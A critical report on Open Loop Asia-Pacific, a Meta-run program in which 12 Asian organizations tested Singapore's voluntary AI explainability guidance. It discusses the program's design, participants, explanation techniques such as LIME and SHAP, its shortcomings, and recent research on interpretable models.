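# Open Loop Asia-Pacific: Testing Singapore's AI Explainability Guidance with Companies

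## Who ran the program and what guidance it tested

Open Loop Asia-Pacific was a program in which Meta, the parent company of Facebook, and two Singapore government bodies had 12 organizations from the region try out Singapore's voluntary guidance on explaining artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It ran from April 2020 to March 2021. The government partners were the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the information, communications and media sectors, and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which is part of IMDA. Each participant picked one of its own AI products, used the guidance to design an explanation for it, and reported back to the organizers. *AI Transparency & Explainability* (2022), the resulting report to policymakers by Norberto Nuno Gomes de Andrade, who was Meta's policy lead for AI ethics, contains findings, five recommendations and the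 text that the participants worked from.

BasisAI, whose machine learning platform the participants used, gave July 2020 as the start and said the prototyping lasted six months. Andrade also writes that the participants' work took half a year. The longer period probably includes recruitment and preparation.

### Policy prototyping and the partnership with Singapore

Open Loop is Meta's wider program for testing rules and guidance on AI and other new technologies with companies and policymakers. Its method, policy prototyping, is to give a draft or existing rule to the people who would have to follow it, watch them apply it, and revise it based on what they report. Meta, then called Facebook, announced the program in January 2021, when the Singapore work was already well under way.

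Facebook's *Introducing Open Loop, a global program bridging tech and policy innovation* (2021) describes the program in four steps. Open Loop and its partners first create a policy prototype, a text of rules or guidance on a single topic. Companies then apply the text to their own products, while the organizers ask how clear, applicable and effective they find it. Next, the participants use those lessons to improve the text. Finally, Open Loop takes recommendations to policymakers.

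Open Loop's stated aim was to test laws and regulations "before they are enacted". That fits the European program whose results Facebook released on the same day, in which ten companies tried out a prototype law requiring AI risk assessments. It fits Singapore less well, because PDPC had published the guidance three months before the program began and, since the guidance is voluntary, there was nothing to enact. Open Loop could instead test whether the guidance works when a company tries to follow it. Andrade lists two aims for the guidance, to recommend improvements to it and to contribute to its wider adoption. The second aim is promotional, which puts it slightly at odds with the first.

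According to IMDA's *About Policy Prototyping*, the authority had worked with Facebook on policy prototyping projects since October 2018, through a Facebook accelerator for startups in Singapore. Startups reworked their products with designers, officials and academics at workshops called "Design Jams". IMDA counts four "seasons" of this work and lists four reports: one on notice and consent in late 2019, two on explaining AI in May and July 2022, and one on data and consent in the metaverse in June 2023. Andrade's is the July 2022 report. The May 2022 report came from TTC Labs, a design lab that Meta started and supports.

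Explainability was a theme from the first season. TTC Labs' *People-centric Approaches to Notice, Consent, and Disclosure* (2019) shows a mock-up by Jumper, a startup that lets merchants sell through messaging apps. A customer asks a chatbot for jackets, and the chatbot suggests a product category. If the customer wants more detail, the chatbot shows the piece of data behind the suggestion and offers controls to change or turn off future recommendations.

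PDPC also thanks Facebook, among nearly forty organizations, for feedback on the guidance, and uses Facebook's "Why am I seeing this post?" feature as an example of good communication with users. Meta was also one of the 12 participants. The program was a joint exercise among partners rather than an outside evaluation, though this doesn't make its findings wrong.

### The Model Framework and its companion guide

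The guidance comes in two documents. The main one is PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), usually called the Model Framework. PDPC launched it at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2019 and issued a second edition, which Open Loop tested, on 21 January 2020. It is for organizations of any size, in any sector, that deploy AI at scale, but not for those that are only updating off-the-shelf software that now includes some AI.

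The Model Framework is voluntary, and companies that adopt it must still comply with existing law. PDPC says adoption will help a company demonstrate that it handles data accountably. How much of the framework to adopt depends on how complex the AI is, how large a part it plays in decisions, and how likely and severe its effects on individuals are. For example, an autonomous medical diagnosis calls for more care than a product recommendation.

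Two principles stand at the head of the document:

- Organizations that use AI in decision-making should make sure that the process is explainable, transparent and fair.
- AI solutions should be human-centric, with people's well-being and safety as primary considerations.

PDPC acknowledges that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are impossible, and asks organizations to come as close as they can. Its practical advice covers four areas: internal governance, the degree of human involvement in decisions, operations management (including building and maintaining models), and communication with stakeholders.

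The second document is the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organizations, or ISAGO, which IMDA and PDPC developed with the World Economic Forum. It appeared in January 2020 as the World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020). It turns the Model Framework into a long list of questions, with practices to consider beside them. One question is whether the organization can explain how its model works and how it arrives at a particular prediction. The introduction warns organizations not to attempt every practice, since many won't apply to them, and the guide marks some items as relevant only in limited scenarios.

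### Transparency and explainability

Andrade distinguishes transparency from explainability, two terms that policy documents often conflate. Transparency is an outsider's ability to access an AI system's algorithm, training data or model. Explainability is a person's ability to understand how the system produces a given output. A company could therefore publish its entire model without most readers understanding how it produces its outputs.

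Andrade goes further and calls transparency a prerequisite for understanding, which seems too strong if taken literally. A bank can tell a customer why it refused a loan without giving the customer any access to the model, and several of the techniques described below work the same way. The developer needs to be able to run the model, but the person receiving the explanation does not.

The Model Framework uses the words differently again. For PDPC, an algorithm is explainable if someone can explain how it functions and how it arrives at a prediction, and explainability is one of several measures that increase an algorithm's transparency. Explainability is therefore a property of the algorithm, whereas for Andrade it depends on what a particular person understands. The difference matters for this test because a company could satisfy PDPC's definition with a technical document that no customer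 would understand.

The program focused on explainability because of a gap in how companies used it. Citing research by Umang Bhatt and colleagues, Andrade observes that companies mostly used explanation techniques internally, to help engineers find errors and debug models. The people affected by the models seldom saw the results, and developers had little idea how to build explanations for anyone outside engineering.

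### What the policy prototype contained

The policy prototype, the text that participants received, fills seven pages of the report's annex. Andrade describes it both as a summary of the two documents and as a curated selection of excerpts. The second description is accurate, because most of the wording comes nearly unchanged from PDPC and the World Economic Forum. What the report calls "co-developing" the prototype therefore meant choosing passages, mainly from the parts on operations management and stakeholder communication.

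The first group of passages concerns the model. PDPC recommends that organizations document how they trained and selected a model, why they made those choices, and what they did about the risks they found, so that they can account for decisions later. They should also describe the system's design and expected behavior in product descriptions and technical specifications. An organization that bought its AI can ask the supplier for help. If nobody can explain the algorithm, the organization can still explain what part the algorithm's predictions play in the final decision.

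For models that are hard to interpret, often called "black boxes", the text recommends supplementary explanation tools. PDPC calls them supplementary because no single technical method makes every model explainable. The prototype names the tools but barely describes them. Participants also received a separate technical guide that describes them. The four techniques below come up most often in discussions of the subject.

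A surrogate model is a second, simpler model, often a short decision tree, that a developer trains to imitate the outputs of a complex one. People can then read the surrogate as an approximate account of the complex model. But a surrogate simple enough to read may miss the interactions that drive the original, so the developer has to check how closely their outputs match.

**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction at a time. It generates many slightly altered versions of the case, runs them through the complex model, and fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original. The simple model shows which features mattered near that case. There is no settled way to decide how close a version must be to count as near, and Andrade warns that small changes in that choice can produce very different explanations.

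**SHAP** (SHapley Additive exPlanations) also explains single predictions. It uses a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. It measures how much the prediction changes when a feature's real value replaces a stand-in value, repeats this for every combination of the other features, and takes a weighted average.

To see how SHAP works, suppose a lender's model scores a typical applicant at 50 and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 45. One applicant has a good income and heavy debts. The model gives her 60 if only her income is entered, 30 if only her debts are entered, and 36 if both are. Each feature's effect depends on which one is entered first, so SHAP averages that effect over the two orders.

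| Order of entry | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | +10 | −24 |
| Debt, then income | +6 | −20 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +8 | −22 |

The two averages add up to −14, the difference between the applicant's score of 36 and the typical score of 50. The number of combinations to score grows from four with two features to more than a million with twenty, so practical versions of SHAP rely on approximations. The standard method also treats features as independent. Income and debt usually are not, so the stand-in values can describe applicants who would never exist.

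**Counterfactual explanations** tell a person what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. In PDPC's example, a loan applicant learns that the lender would have said yes if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. This would probably be more useful to the invented applicant above than a SHAP value of −22, because it gives her something to aim for. PDPC offers such statements, along with comparisons to similar applicants, because technical explanations may not enlighten "the man on the street". But many different changes might reverse a decision, and the choice of which one to mention can be arbitrary. A counterfactual also doesn't show how the model works, so it does little to expose a harmful pattern inside it.

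### Telling people about AI decisions

The rest of the prototype covers what to tell people and when. PDPC encourages organizations to disclose that a product uses AI, for example by telling website visitors that they are talking to a chatbot. Organizations can also tell people how an AI decision may affect them and whether it is reversible. A lender might tell an applicant that a poor credit rating could lead other lenders to refuse a loan too, and that further evidence of creditworthiness could change the result.

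Organizations should then set a policy on which explanations they give, when they give them, and who is responsible for them. An explanation may cover how AI works within a decision process, how and why the organization reached a specific decision, or what the consequences are. It may form part of general communication or answer an individual's request.

PDPC points to the principle of equivalence as the standard for such explanations, which holds that AI decisions should meet the same standards of disclosure as human decisions. A bank that gives reasons when a loan officer turns someone down should also give reasons when a model does. The principle is easy to understand, and it spares AI from demands that nobody makes of people. But it only carries over the standard a company already has, so a bank that never explained its officers' refusals could satisfy it without explaining its model's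 refusals either.

Finally, organizations should fit each explanation to its audience, purpose and context. The audience may be outside the organization (consumers, regulators, business partners, society at large) or inside it (the board, management, employees). The World Economic Forum suggests that an explanation might cover, among other things, the training data, the model's features and their weights, the role of humans, and the effect on users. It also separates explanations of process, such as how the developers chose the data and the model, from explanations of outcome, meaning what the system is for and how it affects its users. For less technical readers, it recommends plain indicators, such as "high/medium/low" instead of percentages. An organization can also map the stages a customer goes through and decide what to explain at each, to avoid tiring people with too much information.

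The prototype phrases almost all of this guidance as something to "consider". It has no test for whether an explanation is good enough, and it doesn't rank the practices by importance or cost. This is partly due to the choice of excerpts, which omit the World Economic Forum's warning against attempting everything and a paragraph in which PDPC admits that even the most essential measures may not be feasible or cost-effective for every algorithm.

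They also omit the paragraph on when not to explain. In it, PDPC accepts that disclosing how a fraud or money-laundering detector works may help criminals avoid it, and that details of a proprietary algorithm may reveal confidential business information. Participants later raised both concerns themselves. Some may still have seen the paragraph, because Andrade notes that the organizers brought further provisions from the two documents to one-to-one interviews, choosing them to suit each company's product and audience.

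## The twelve participants and how the test worked

Eleven of the 12 participants came from Singapore, Indonesia, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Andrade lists the other, Meta, as "global". The table shows the AI application each participant chose to explain.

| Participant | Place | Business | AI application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukalapak | Indonesia | Online marketplace for small businesses | Score that flags sellers who may be scammers |
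| Deloitte | Singapore | Consulting and professional services | Tool that predicts which customers will leave |
| Evercomm | Singapore | Energy management | Digital assistant, combined with internet-connected devices, for smaller firms |
| Halosis | Indonesia | Tools for people who sell through social media | Virtual assistant for those sellers |
| Meta | Global | Social media | Favorites, which moves posts from up to 30 chosen friends and pages higher in Facebook's feed |
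| Ngee Ann Polytechnic | Singapore | Higher education | EVA, a chatbot that helps students enroll |
| Nodeflux | Indonesia | Computer vision, including face recognition | Software that analyzes images and video |
| Qiscus | Singapore and Indonesia | Chat and call software | Unclear |
| QSearch | Taiwan | Social media analysis and influencer marketing | Feature that recommends influencers to brands |
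| Trabble | Singapore | Guest messaging for hotels and travel firms | Language software that helps those firms serve guests |
| Travelflan | Hong Kong | E-commerce and travel technology | Feature that recommends activities, restaurants and tours |
| Traveloka | Indonesia | Travel booking | Tool that ranks hotels matching a search |

Andrade's list describes the applications of Qiscus and Nodeflux in identical words, as video analytics based on computer vision. But Qiscus is a chat company, and the *Omnichannel Conversational Platform* page on its site lists chat products. Somebody probably pasted in the wrong entry, so it is unclear what Qiscus tested. The list also puts Halosis under Singapore in two places and under Indonesia in a third. Indonesia is almost certainly right, since Halosis describes its team as based in Jakarta and Facebook (2020) listed it as Indonesian when announcing that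 year's startup accelerator.

Although some of the 12 participants were startups, they also included two multinationals (Deloitte and Meta), one of Indonesia's largest e-commerce companies (Bukalapak), a major travel business (Traveloka) and a polytechnic (Ngee Ann). The trade press wrongly called them all startups, as in Biometric Update's *Nodeflux and BasisAI partner on face biometrics following explainable AI startup program*. The mix of organizations was deliberate, because Andrade wanted to see how the guidance worked for those with different resources. But he doesn't break the findings down by size, so readers can't tell whether the startups struggled more.

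The participants come from varied sectors, but none is a bank, insurer, hospital or recruiter. Andrade calls the sectors "diversified and representative", even though he names finance, healthcare and employment as areas where AI has critical effects on people. Seven of the 11 known applications rank things, recommend them or chat with customers. Their mistakes, such as a poor hotel suggestion, usually do little harm. Mistakes in Bukalapak's score or Nodeflux's video analysis are more serious, since the score could deprive an honest seller of income and the video analysis could misidentify somebody. Under the Model Framework, companies should take more care as the possible harm grows, so the program mostly tried the guidance on products that require the least care.

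### Recruitment

According to Andrade, most participants came through the startup accelerator that Meta and IMDA ran together. Facebook named 14 startups in the accelerator's second cohort on 31 March 2020, and Halosis, Qiscus, Trabble and Travelflan from that cohort joined Open Loop. Others may have come from the first cohort, which had 11 startups, according to KrASIA's *Facebook's first accelerator program in Asia kicks off, welcoming 11 startups* (2019). The larger organizations may have been among the "selected industry partners" that IMDA mentions alongside the startups.

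The accelerator's entry criteria probably affected the feedback. Facebook chose startups partly for how they used its products, such as Messenger, and partly for how responsibly they used data. Facebook gave adopting the Model Framework as one example of responsible use. Open Loop then applied its own criteria of geography, size, sector and motivation for AI explainability.

The group was therefore probably friendlier than average to both Meta and the guidance, so its praise is less informative than its complaints. If companies that wanted to explain their AI found the guidance hard to apply, companies with no particular interest in doing so would probably find it harder.

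### The scenario chart

Before building anything, each participant had to define two explainability scenarios. A scenario fixes who an explanation is for, the circumstances in which that person receives it, what it should achieve and what information it contains. The participants chose from a chart of options:

| Element | Options |
|---|---|
| Audience | Regulator or auditor; business partner; consumer; society |
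| Context | Investigation; complaint; business relationship; general use |
| Purpose | Raise awareness that AI is in use; explain product features; show that the system works correctly; enable feedback; involve users in improving the system; enable recourse or opting out; change future behavior |
| Content | Rationale; data and model; responsibility; safety and performance; fairness; impact |

The kinds of content come from a project by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute on explaining AI decisions. "Responsibility" covers who develops and manages the system, and "impact" covers its effects on individuals. All four audiences are outside the organization, although PDPC's guidance also covers boards, managers and employees. The focus on outside audiences fits the program's aim of taking explanations beyond the engineering department.

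Four audiences, four contexts, seven purposes and six kinds of content give 672 combinations. (The drawn version of the chart omits one purpose, involving users, which would leave 576.) Many combinations make little sense, such as one that pairs a business relationship with society at large. With two scenarios for each of its 12 participants, the program could cover at most 24 combinations.

Andrade doesn't list which scenarios each participant chose, so this example is invented. Suppose Bukalapak's model gives a seller a high scam score, the marketplace hides her listings, and she complains. The scenario might combine consumer, complaint, recourse and rationale. She needs to know what raised her score and what she can do about it. Bukalapak might tell her that her account is two weeks old, that three buyers reported missing parcels, and that an employee will review the decision if she sends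 proof of delivery.

Now suppose a regulator investigates whether the marketplace treats its sellers properly. The scenario becomes regulator, investigation, correct operation, and safety and performance. The regulator needs error rates. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sellers are scammers, and the model flags 80 of them along with 198 (2%) of the 9,900 honest sellers. Then 71% of the 278 flagged sellers are honest. That figure matters a great deal to a regulator deciding whether Bukalapak should hide listings without a human check. It would be little use to the seller, who still wouldn't know why the model flagged her, and the regulator would learn almost nothing about the other 277 cases from her explanation.

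Bukalapak could also show the regulator its full list of warning signs in confidence, which it couldn't safely do with sellers.

The chart's categories overlap in this example. A small seller fits both "consumer", which covers any user of the product, and "business partner", which covers clients. The chart also doesn't help a company decide who is owed an explanation, only how to shape one after it has decided whom to address, so a company could choose two easy scenarios and leave out the people with the most to lose.

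### Three phases and a series of "missions"

In the **foundational phase**, participants worked with their scenarios and gave feedback on the policy prototype so the organizers could assess its clarity, effectiveness and actionability. Andrade defines effectiveness as how far following the guidance leads to its goals, namely decisions that are explainable, transparent and fair, and AI that is human-centric. But his evidence for effectiveness is participants' opinions of the text, given before they had built their explanations. Those opinions show how useful the guidance seemed, which may differ from how well it works.

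In the **procedural phase**, which focused on the technology, participants selected explanation techniques and answered questions about the trade-offs they met. The organizers told them not to disclose confidential information and to describe their algorithms in general terms. Few businesses would have joined otherwise, but the organizers therefore had little way to check whether a technique suited the model or worked properly.

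In the **delivery phase**, participants designed the interface through which people would see the explanation and planned where, when and how to present it. Ideally they would then have tried it on members of the intended audience.

The organizers followed all this through mobile ethnography, using an app called dscout. They sent participants "missions", which could be questions, small tasks, requests for short videos or invitations to a live conversation. Market researchers use the method to learn how people use a product in daily life, and Andrade's team applied it to a policy text. The method suited the pandemic and let participants record their reactions while they worked instead of having to recall them months later. Much of the process was self-reporting, since the organizers saw what participants chose to write, film or say, though Andrade describes it as observing how companies built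 their explanations.

Andrade thanks 34 people who represented the participants, about three for each organization. They included chief executives, data scientists, software developers, product managers and designers, with fewer people from policy or compliance. The feedback therefore comes mostly from people who build and sell products, which makes it more useful for judging whether engineers can follow the guidance than whether a compliance department could.

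The prototyping ended in January 2021, according to Biometric Update. The program ended in March, so the last two months were probably spent wrapping up.

### The technical partners and their guide

Four organizations helped the participants. AI Singapore, a national program that promotes AI research and use, provided mentors for the technical work. It had already built its own checklist from the Model Framework after carrying out roughly 60 or more AI projects. It told the organizers that many clients ask only for higher productivity or revenue and don't consider explainability.

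BasisAI, a Singapore technology firm, also provided mentors and offered participants its platform, Bedrock. Companies use Bedrock to deploy machine learning models, and it has features for explaining them and checking their fairness. Deloitte, for example, used it to add such features to its decision-making models. Aicadium, another Singapore technology company, bought BasisAI in August 2021, so Andrade refers to BasisAI as Aicadium.

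For the delivery phase, TTC Labs supplied a slide template and coached participants on pitching their work. Craig Walker, a design and research firm, gave talks on designing explanations for users.

The technical guide that participants received alongside the policy prototype runs to about forty pages. It opens with eight steps:

1. Determine what risks the AI system poses.
2. Decide how much information and interpretability those risks call for.
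3. Consider whether people need to understand the model as a whole or only its individual outputs.
4. Set the goals of the explanation and identify its audiences.
5. Decide what to disclose to each audience.
6. Collect the elements of the explanation.
7. Put the necessary technical and organizational measures in place.
8. Evaluate the explanation and keep it up to date.

The rest catalogs ten types of algorithm that people can interpret directly, such as small decision trees, and four that need extra tools, such as neural networks. It then covers the explanation techniques and links to tutorials and code.

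Andrade notes that the organizers neither tested this guide nor asked for specific feedback on it. That was a missed opportunity, because participants wanted more practical detail than the prototype gave them, and the guide was the obvious place to find it. The mentors, platform and coaching also make the results harder to interpret. Any good explanations participants produced may be due mostly to this help, which an ordinary company that downloads Singapore's guidance doesn't get.

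### What went wrong

Andrade writes that giving each participant two scenarios had seemed logical in theory but proved "overly burdensome", especially once companies had to choose techniques and weigh trade-offs for both. He recommends one scenario per participant in future programs.

The technical work also took longer than planned. Explainability was new to most participants, and the organizers had relied too much on the guide and the mentoring to speed up the work. Some explanations never became working parts of a product.

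The companies' commitment also fluctuated as their priorities changed, particularly during the pandemic, and staff had less time for the program. This is hard to reconcile with Andrade's earlier statement that every company stayed committed and motivated. He doesn't say whether any participant abandoned a scenario or how many finished both. For later programs, he suggests more regular contact, open office hours, and a design that still works if some participants drop out.

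The most damaging problem was that no participant tested its explanation with the people it was meant for. Time and resources ran short, so the organizers held demonstrations at the final workshop instead, where selected companies presented drafts, mock-ups and technical documents to the program's partners and to each other. These viewers could spot a confusing screen, but they already knew what the explanation was meant to convey. The program therefore collected no evidence on the central question in explainability, which is whether the intended audience, such as a hotel guest or a marketplace seller, would understand the explanation. The technical guide suggests checking whether users understand what they are told in its eighth step.

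### How far the design can be trusted

The program had no comparison group. The organizers could have given some companies the policy prototype and others only a short statement of principles, then compared the explanations the companies produced, but with 12 organizations this would have been a weak experiment. User tests would have been more practical, since hundreds of users of a single product, such as Traveloka's hotel ranking, could have tried two versions of an explanation.

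Andrade also gives few counts, attributing views instead to "several" participants, "a number of" them or "the vast majority". Counts would have been easy to give for 12 organizations, and it matters whether three or ten of them held a view. Many quotations appear without a company name, and readers see only selected quotations instead of the full responses. Qualitative research like this can still reveal problems that a policy's designers missed, but it can't show how common those problems are.

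Meta's roles in the program are another reason for caution. It supported, designed and ran the program, was one of the 12 participants, and employed the person who wrote up the results. It also has a direct interest in how governments regulate explanations of AI. Some participants had reason to stay on good terms with Meta. Qiscus, for example, sells access to the business version of WhatsApp, which Meta owns. No independent party could check whether any of this affected the findings.

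*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, suggests why this matters. In 15 of its 17 interviews about US AI policy, experts said that companies exert influence by setting the agenda. But the paper also stresses that industry participation can give regulators expertise they lack.

BasisAI also had a commercial interest, since it mentored participants on a platform it sells. After the program, it signed a partnership with Nodeflux to develop explanations for face recognition and object detection. A mentor that gains a client this way isn't a neutral judge of what companies need. Still, the deal is among the better signs that the program had some practical effect, because it means at least one participant thought explainability was worth pursuing afterwards.

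IMDA staff joined the main sessions and contributed throughout, so Meta would have found it hard to misrepresent what happened in them. But IMDA had helped write the guidance and wanted companies to adopt it, and participants may have softened their criticism in front of a regulator.

Andrade's openness about failures counts in his favor, since a purely promotional account would have left them out. He is less careful in the executive summary, where he describes the delivery phase as including tests with the intended audience, although the later chapters show that those tests never took place.

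## What the participants reported and designed

Participants found the policy prototype easy to read but hard to act on. When Andrade asked them to judge its clarity, effectiveness and actionability, they were most favorable about its clarity and least favorable about its actionability.

### The verdict on the text

Participants liked the informal language and the way the text stated a goal in one short sentence before adding details and examples. One had expected a standard legal document and was surprised at how easy the text was to digest. Andrade mentions a few unclear passages and names one, the principle of equivalence.

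Participants complained more often about relevance. Companies that sell only to other businesses had to read advice on communicating with consumers. General disclosure requirements also fit poorly when different companies build, deploy and monitor the same system. Participants wanted guidance tailored to particular roles and uses. Andrade agrees but warns that a general document can't cover every case.

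On effectiveness, participants said the text made them aware of AI ethics and pointed out the main risks. One admitted that the company had "never really considered AI ethics". That is a benefit, but it doesn't meet Andrade's own definition of effectiveness, because nobody measured whether the participants' products changed. Participants were also partly judging the framework's foreword, objectives and guiding principles, which are the passages most likely to raise awareness but least likely to change a product.

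Participants had a long list of things they missed:

- They wanted yardsticks, such as numerical indicators of explainability and fairness, so that they could measure their progress.
- They wanted examples of failures as well as successes, with the consequences of each and the difficulties to expect.
- The text mentions training professionals in ethical AI, but participants wanted to know what the training should cover.

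They also thought companies would make little use of the guidance unless senior management endorsed it. AI Singapore made a similar point to Andrade, saying that developers who hear only that their models must be fair don't know which measure of fairness to use, or when a given measure is irrelevant.

Some of this material probably existed already. Andrade says ISAGO contains an extensive list of industry examples, but few appeared in the excerpts that participants read. The participants' complaint is therefore only partly about Singapore's guidance, since it also reflects which excerpts were selected.

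The guidance did worst on actionability. Participants doubted that they could turn the text into concrete outputs, and thought engineers, product designers and AI researchers would need much more detail. They suggested tying each recommendation to a stage in building an AI product, such as training, testing or validation. For a hotel-ranking tool, developers might record during training why they chose each feature, check during testing that the explanations stay consistent, and decide before release what a traveler will see. This would also make the guidance more relevant, since each team could go straight to the recommendations for its own stage.

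Participants rated the guidance well for clarity and poorly for actionability, possibly for the same reason. Advice to "consider" a practice is easy to read because it leaves the hard decisions to companies. Adding thresholds and procedures would make the guidance more useful, but also longer and more technical.

### Security, trade secrets and understanding

When participants turned to the technical work, they described four trade-offs, in which explainability competed with security, accuracy, intellectual property and users' actual understanding.

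Some participants argued that, for security, companies must keep part of an algorithm's workings hidden, because people who know how it works can game it. Others doubted this, since an ordinary user needs far less detail than an attacker does.

People who doubt that explaining an AI system's decisions is dangerous are probably right about most of the products in the program. Telling a traveler that a hotel ranks high because it is cheap and close to the station is harmless. Their argument is much weaker for Bukalapak's scam score. If the marketplace tells sellers that a new account counted against them, scammers learn to use older accounts. They can also open many accounts and collect the reasons given for each.

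Participants worried about disclosing source code and other proprietary information, but Nodeflux, Bukalapak and Deloitte said that explainability should come first when AI could significantly affect people's safety or lives. Nodeflux and Bukalapak's support is somewhat more credible because such a rule could apply to their own products. A company can usually explain a decision without publishing its source code, so explainability and intellectual property protection conflict less than they seem to.

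The last trade-off is between detail and understanding. Participants argued that a long account of an algorithm's logic may confuse users and even make them more suspicious. BasisAI's related lesson from its mentoring was to explain a system over repeated interactions instead of all at once. This is plausible, but the program couldn't check it without user tests. Suspicion also isn't always a bad result. Participants named greater trust in AI as one of their goals, but an honest explanation of a poor system should lower people's trust in it.

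### Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

One participant expressed the usual view that people can follow a decision tree, but that it is less accurate than black-box algorithms. Andrade asks when it makes sense to give up accuracy for transparency. In the invented Bukalapak example, the model wrongly flagged 2% of 9,900 honest sellers. If an interpretable model raised that rate to 3%, it would flag another 99 of them. In return, the marketplace could see exactly how the model produced each score, which would make mistakes easier to find and correct.

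But it isn't clear that Bukalapak would face this choice. In an endnote, Andrade cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), which argues that developers should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. The program's technical guide includes an example from Rudin's work, a scoring system for predicting whether someone will reoffend. The user only has to add and subtract a few small numbers, and according to the guide, the system works as well as some opaque models in use. Rudin and her co-authors restated the argument in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which rejects the idea that developers must choose between an accurate black box and a less accurate interpretable model.

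For data that fits in a spreadsheet, recent evidence mostly supports Rudin. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven generalized additive models with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 datasets. A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so a person can see how much each feature contributed. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though an interpretable model may still be somewhat less accurate on a particular dataset.

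But choosing an interpretable model can take work. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, two newer kinds of model usually did best, one of them a type of generalized additive model. When the task was to sort cases into two classes, no method was reliably better than the others, and the characteristics of a dataset were little help in choosing one. Bukalapak's scam score and Deloitte's prediction of which customers will leave probably both involve sorting cases into two classes, so the companies would have had to try several methods. Models designed to be especially simple also took significantly longer to train. The study compared interpretable models only with each other, so its results don't show how much accuracy a company would lose by giving up a black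 box.

The evidence is also largely limited to tabular data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that deep neural networks generally perform best where data is plentiful, while additive models remain competitive on tabular data, particularly in small datasets. Nodeflux's software analyzes images, and the chatbots work with language. Rudin and her co-authors argue that interpretable models can handle even difficult computer vision benchmarks, but results on tabular data can't confirm that.

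The policy prototype suggests using a simpler model, such as linear regression instead of a neural network, after weighing the trade-offs. This is one item in a long list that also includes LIME and SHAP, and the prototype doesn't say when a company should prefer a simpler model to those methods. Witzel, Gonnet and Snider argue in *Explainable AI Policy* (2024) that policymakers need to make this distinction, especially for high-risk uses. All three work for a company that develops explainable models, so they have an interest in the answer, but their criticism fits the prototype well.

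### How far to trust LIME and SHAP

Rudin's argument is stronger if explanations added afterwards are unreliable, and recent research suggests that they can be. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs of SHAP can give different explanations for the same prediction, even when the model's confidence is high. The variation comes partly from the background cases that SHAP uses for comparison. Using more cases makes the results more stable but takes more computing.

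*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) tested both methods on a neural network, using data on bank customers and home loans. Their average robustness scores were below 0.50, which the paper considers highly unstable. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) is more encouraging about the task Deloitte chose. LIME's explanations of four tree-based models scored between 0.80 and 0.83 for stability on telecom customer data, compared with 0.52 to 0.75 on staff turnover data. The two papers use different scales, so their scores aren't comparable, but the second shows how much stability depends on the data and model. A company would therefore have to test its own explanations before giving them to customers.

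Regulators have another reason to be cautious about AI explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research showing that someone can hide a biased model behind harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations. It also notes that different methods often explain the same prediction differently, and that practitioners resolve these disagreements with improvised rules.

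SHAP can still be useful. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, reasoned that a good explanation of a model should let people reconstruct its predictions. They turned the output of four explanation methods into simple predictors and compared these with the original models on new data. On real datasets whose features depended on one another, SHAP did best.

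However, their test makes SHAP look more reliable than it would be in everyday use, because it averages SHAP values over many cases and random errors tend to cancel out. A seller who appeals against a scam score gets a single explanation, so any error in it is not averaged out.

Selbæk and Hammer's work is also relevant to the participants' request for benchmarks. The two researchers damaged explanations to test whether existing quality measures would rate them as worse, and some widely used measures rated the damaged version as better. Singapore's regulators could hardly have supplied a reliable benchmark for explanation quality in 2020, and they would still struggle to find one now.

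Andrade doesn't report which techniques the participants chose, so it is unclear how far these problems affected their work.

### When should AI meet the human standard?

Participants also debated when a company owes someone an explanation and how good it must be. One possible answer was the principle of equivalence, which applies the disclosure standards for human decisions to AI decisions. Participants accepted it for decisions that significantly affect people's lives. Andrade doesn't give their reasons, but a likely one is that a person who loses a loan or a job needs grounds for an appeal, whether a human or a model made the decision.

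Participants resisted judging AI and people by the same criteria as a general rule, because the right explanation depends on the situation and on what the audience wants to know. They also thought such a rule would obscure the differences between people and machines. One participant argued that the same criteria shouldn't apply to both because AI is best at working efficiently through large databases, while people are better at analyzing a limited set of possible answers.

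This argument is persuasive for some of the program's products. Nobody expects a travel agent to justify the order of 300 hotels, so Traveloka has no obvious human standard to copy. But the differences between people and machines mainly affect the form of an explanation. They don't show that a company should explain less to someone with a lot at stake because it used a model.

Other participants objected to holding AI to a higher standard than people by default, which they thought could slow technical progress. Their objection is to going beyond the equivalence principle, which requires only the same standard. A higher standard may be justified in some settings, though, because a flawed model can repeat one mistake across thousands of decisions.

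### What the companies designed

Andrade describes designs from five participants and proposals from two others, Bukalapak and Deloitte. He doesn't describe the explanations that the remaining five designed, including Meta's. He does show an interactive Meta tool that explains how Instagram ranks posts, but it wasn't part of the program.

Several designs notify people that AI is in use, or give them some control over it, without explaining any particular output. Most also serve the client who uses the system. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such "operators" from "subjects", the people a decision affects. Operators want help making decisions, while subjects may want to understand or contest them.

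**QSearch** produced the most detailed design, a system for brands planning social media influencer campaigns. A client enters an objective, a budget and a time frame. The system lists relevant variables, ranks them by their likely contribution to the result, and flags those in which it has low confidence. The client can reweight or replace a variable and see how the projected outcome changes. After the campaign, a second feature shows which parts did worse than predicted and lists factors that may be linked to the shortfall.

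This partly explains an output, because the client can see what the forecast depends on. But the listed factors are only correlated with the outcome. If a campaign did badly in January, the cause might be the choice of influencer or that people spend less after the holidays. The design also offers nothing to the influencers, who may lose work when the system ranks them low.

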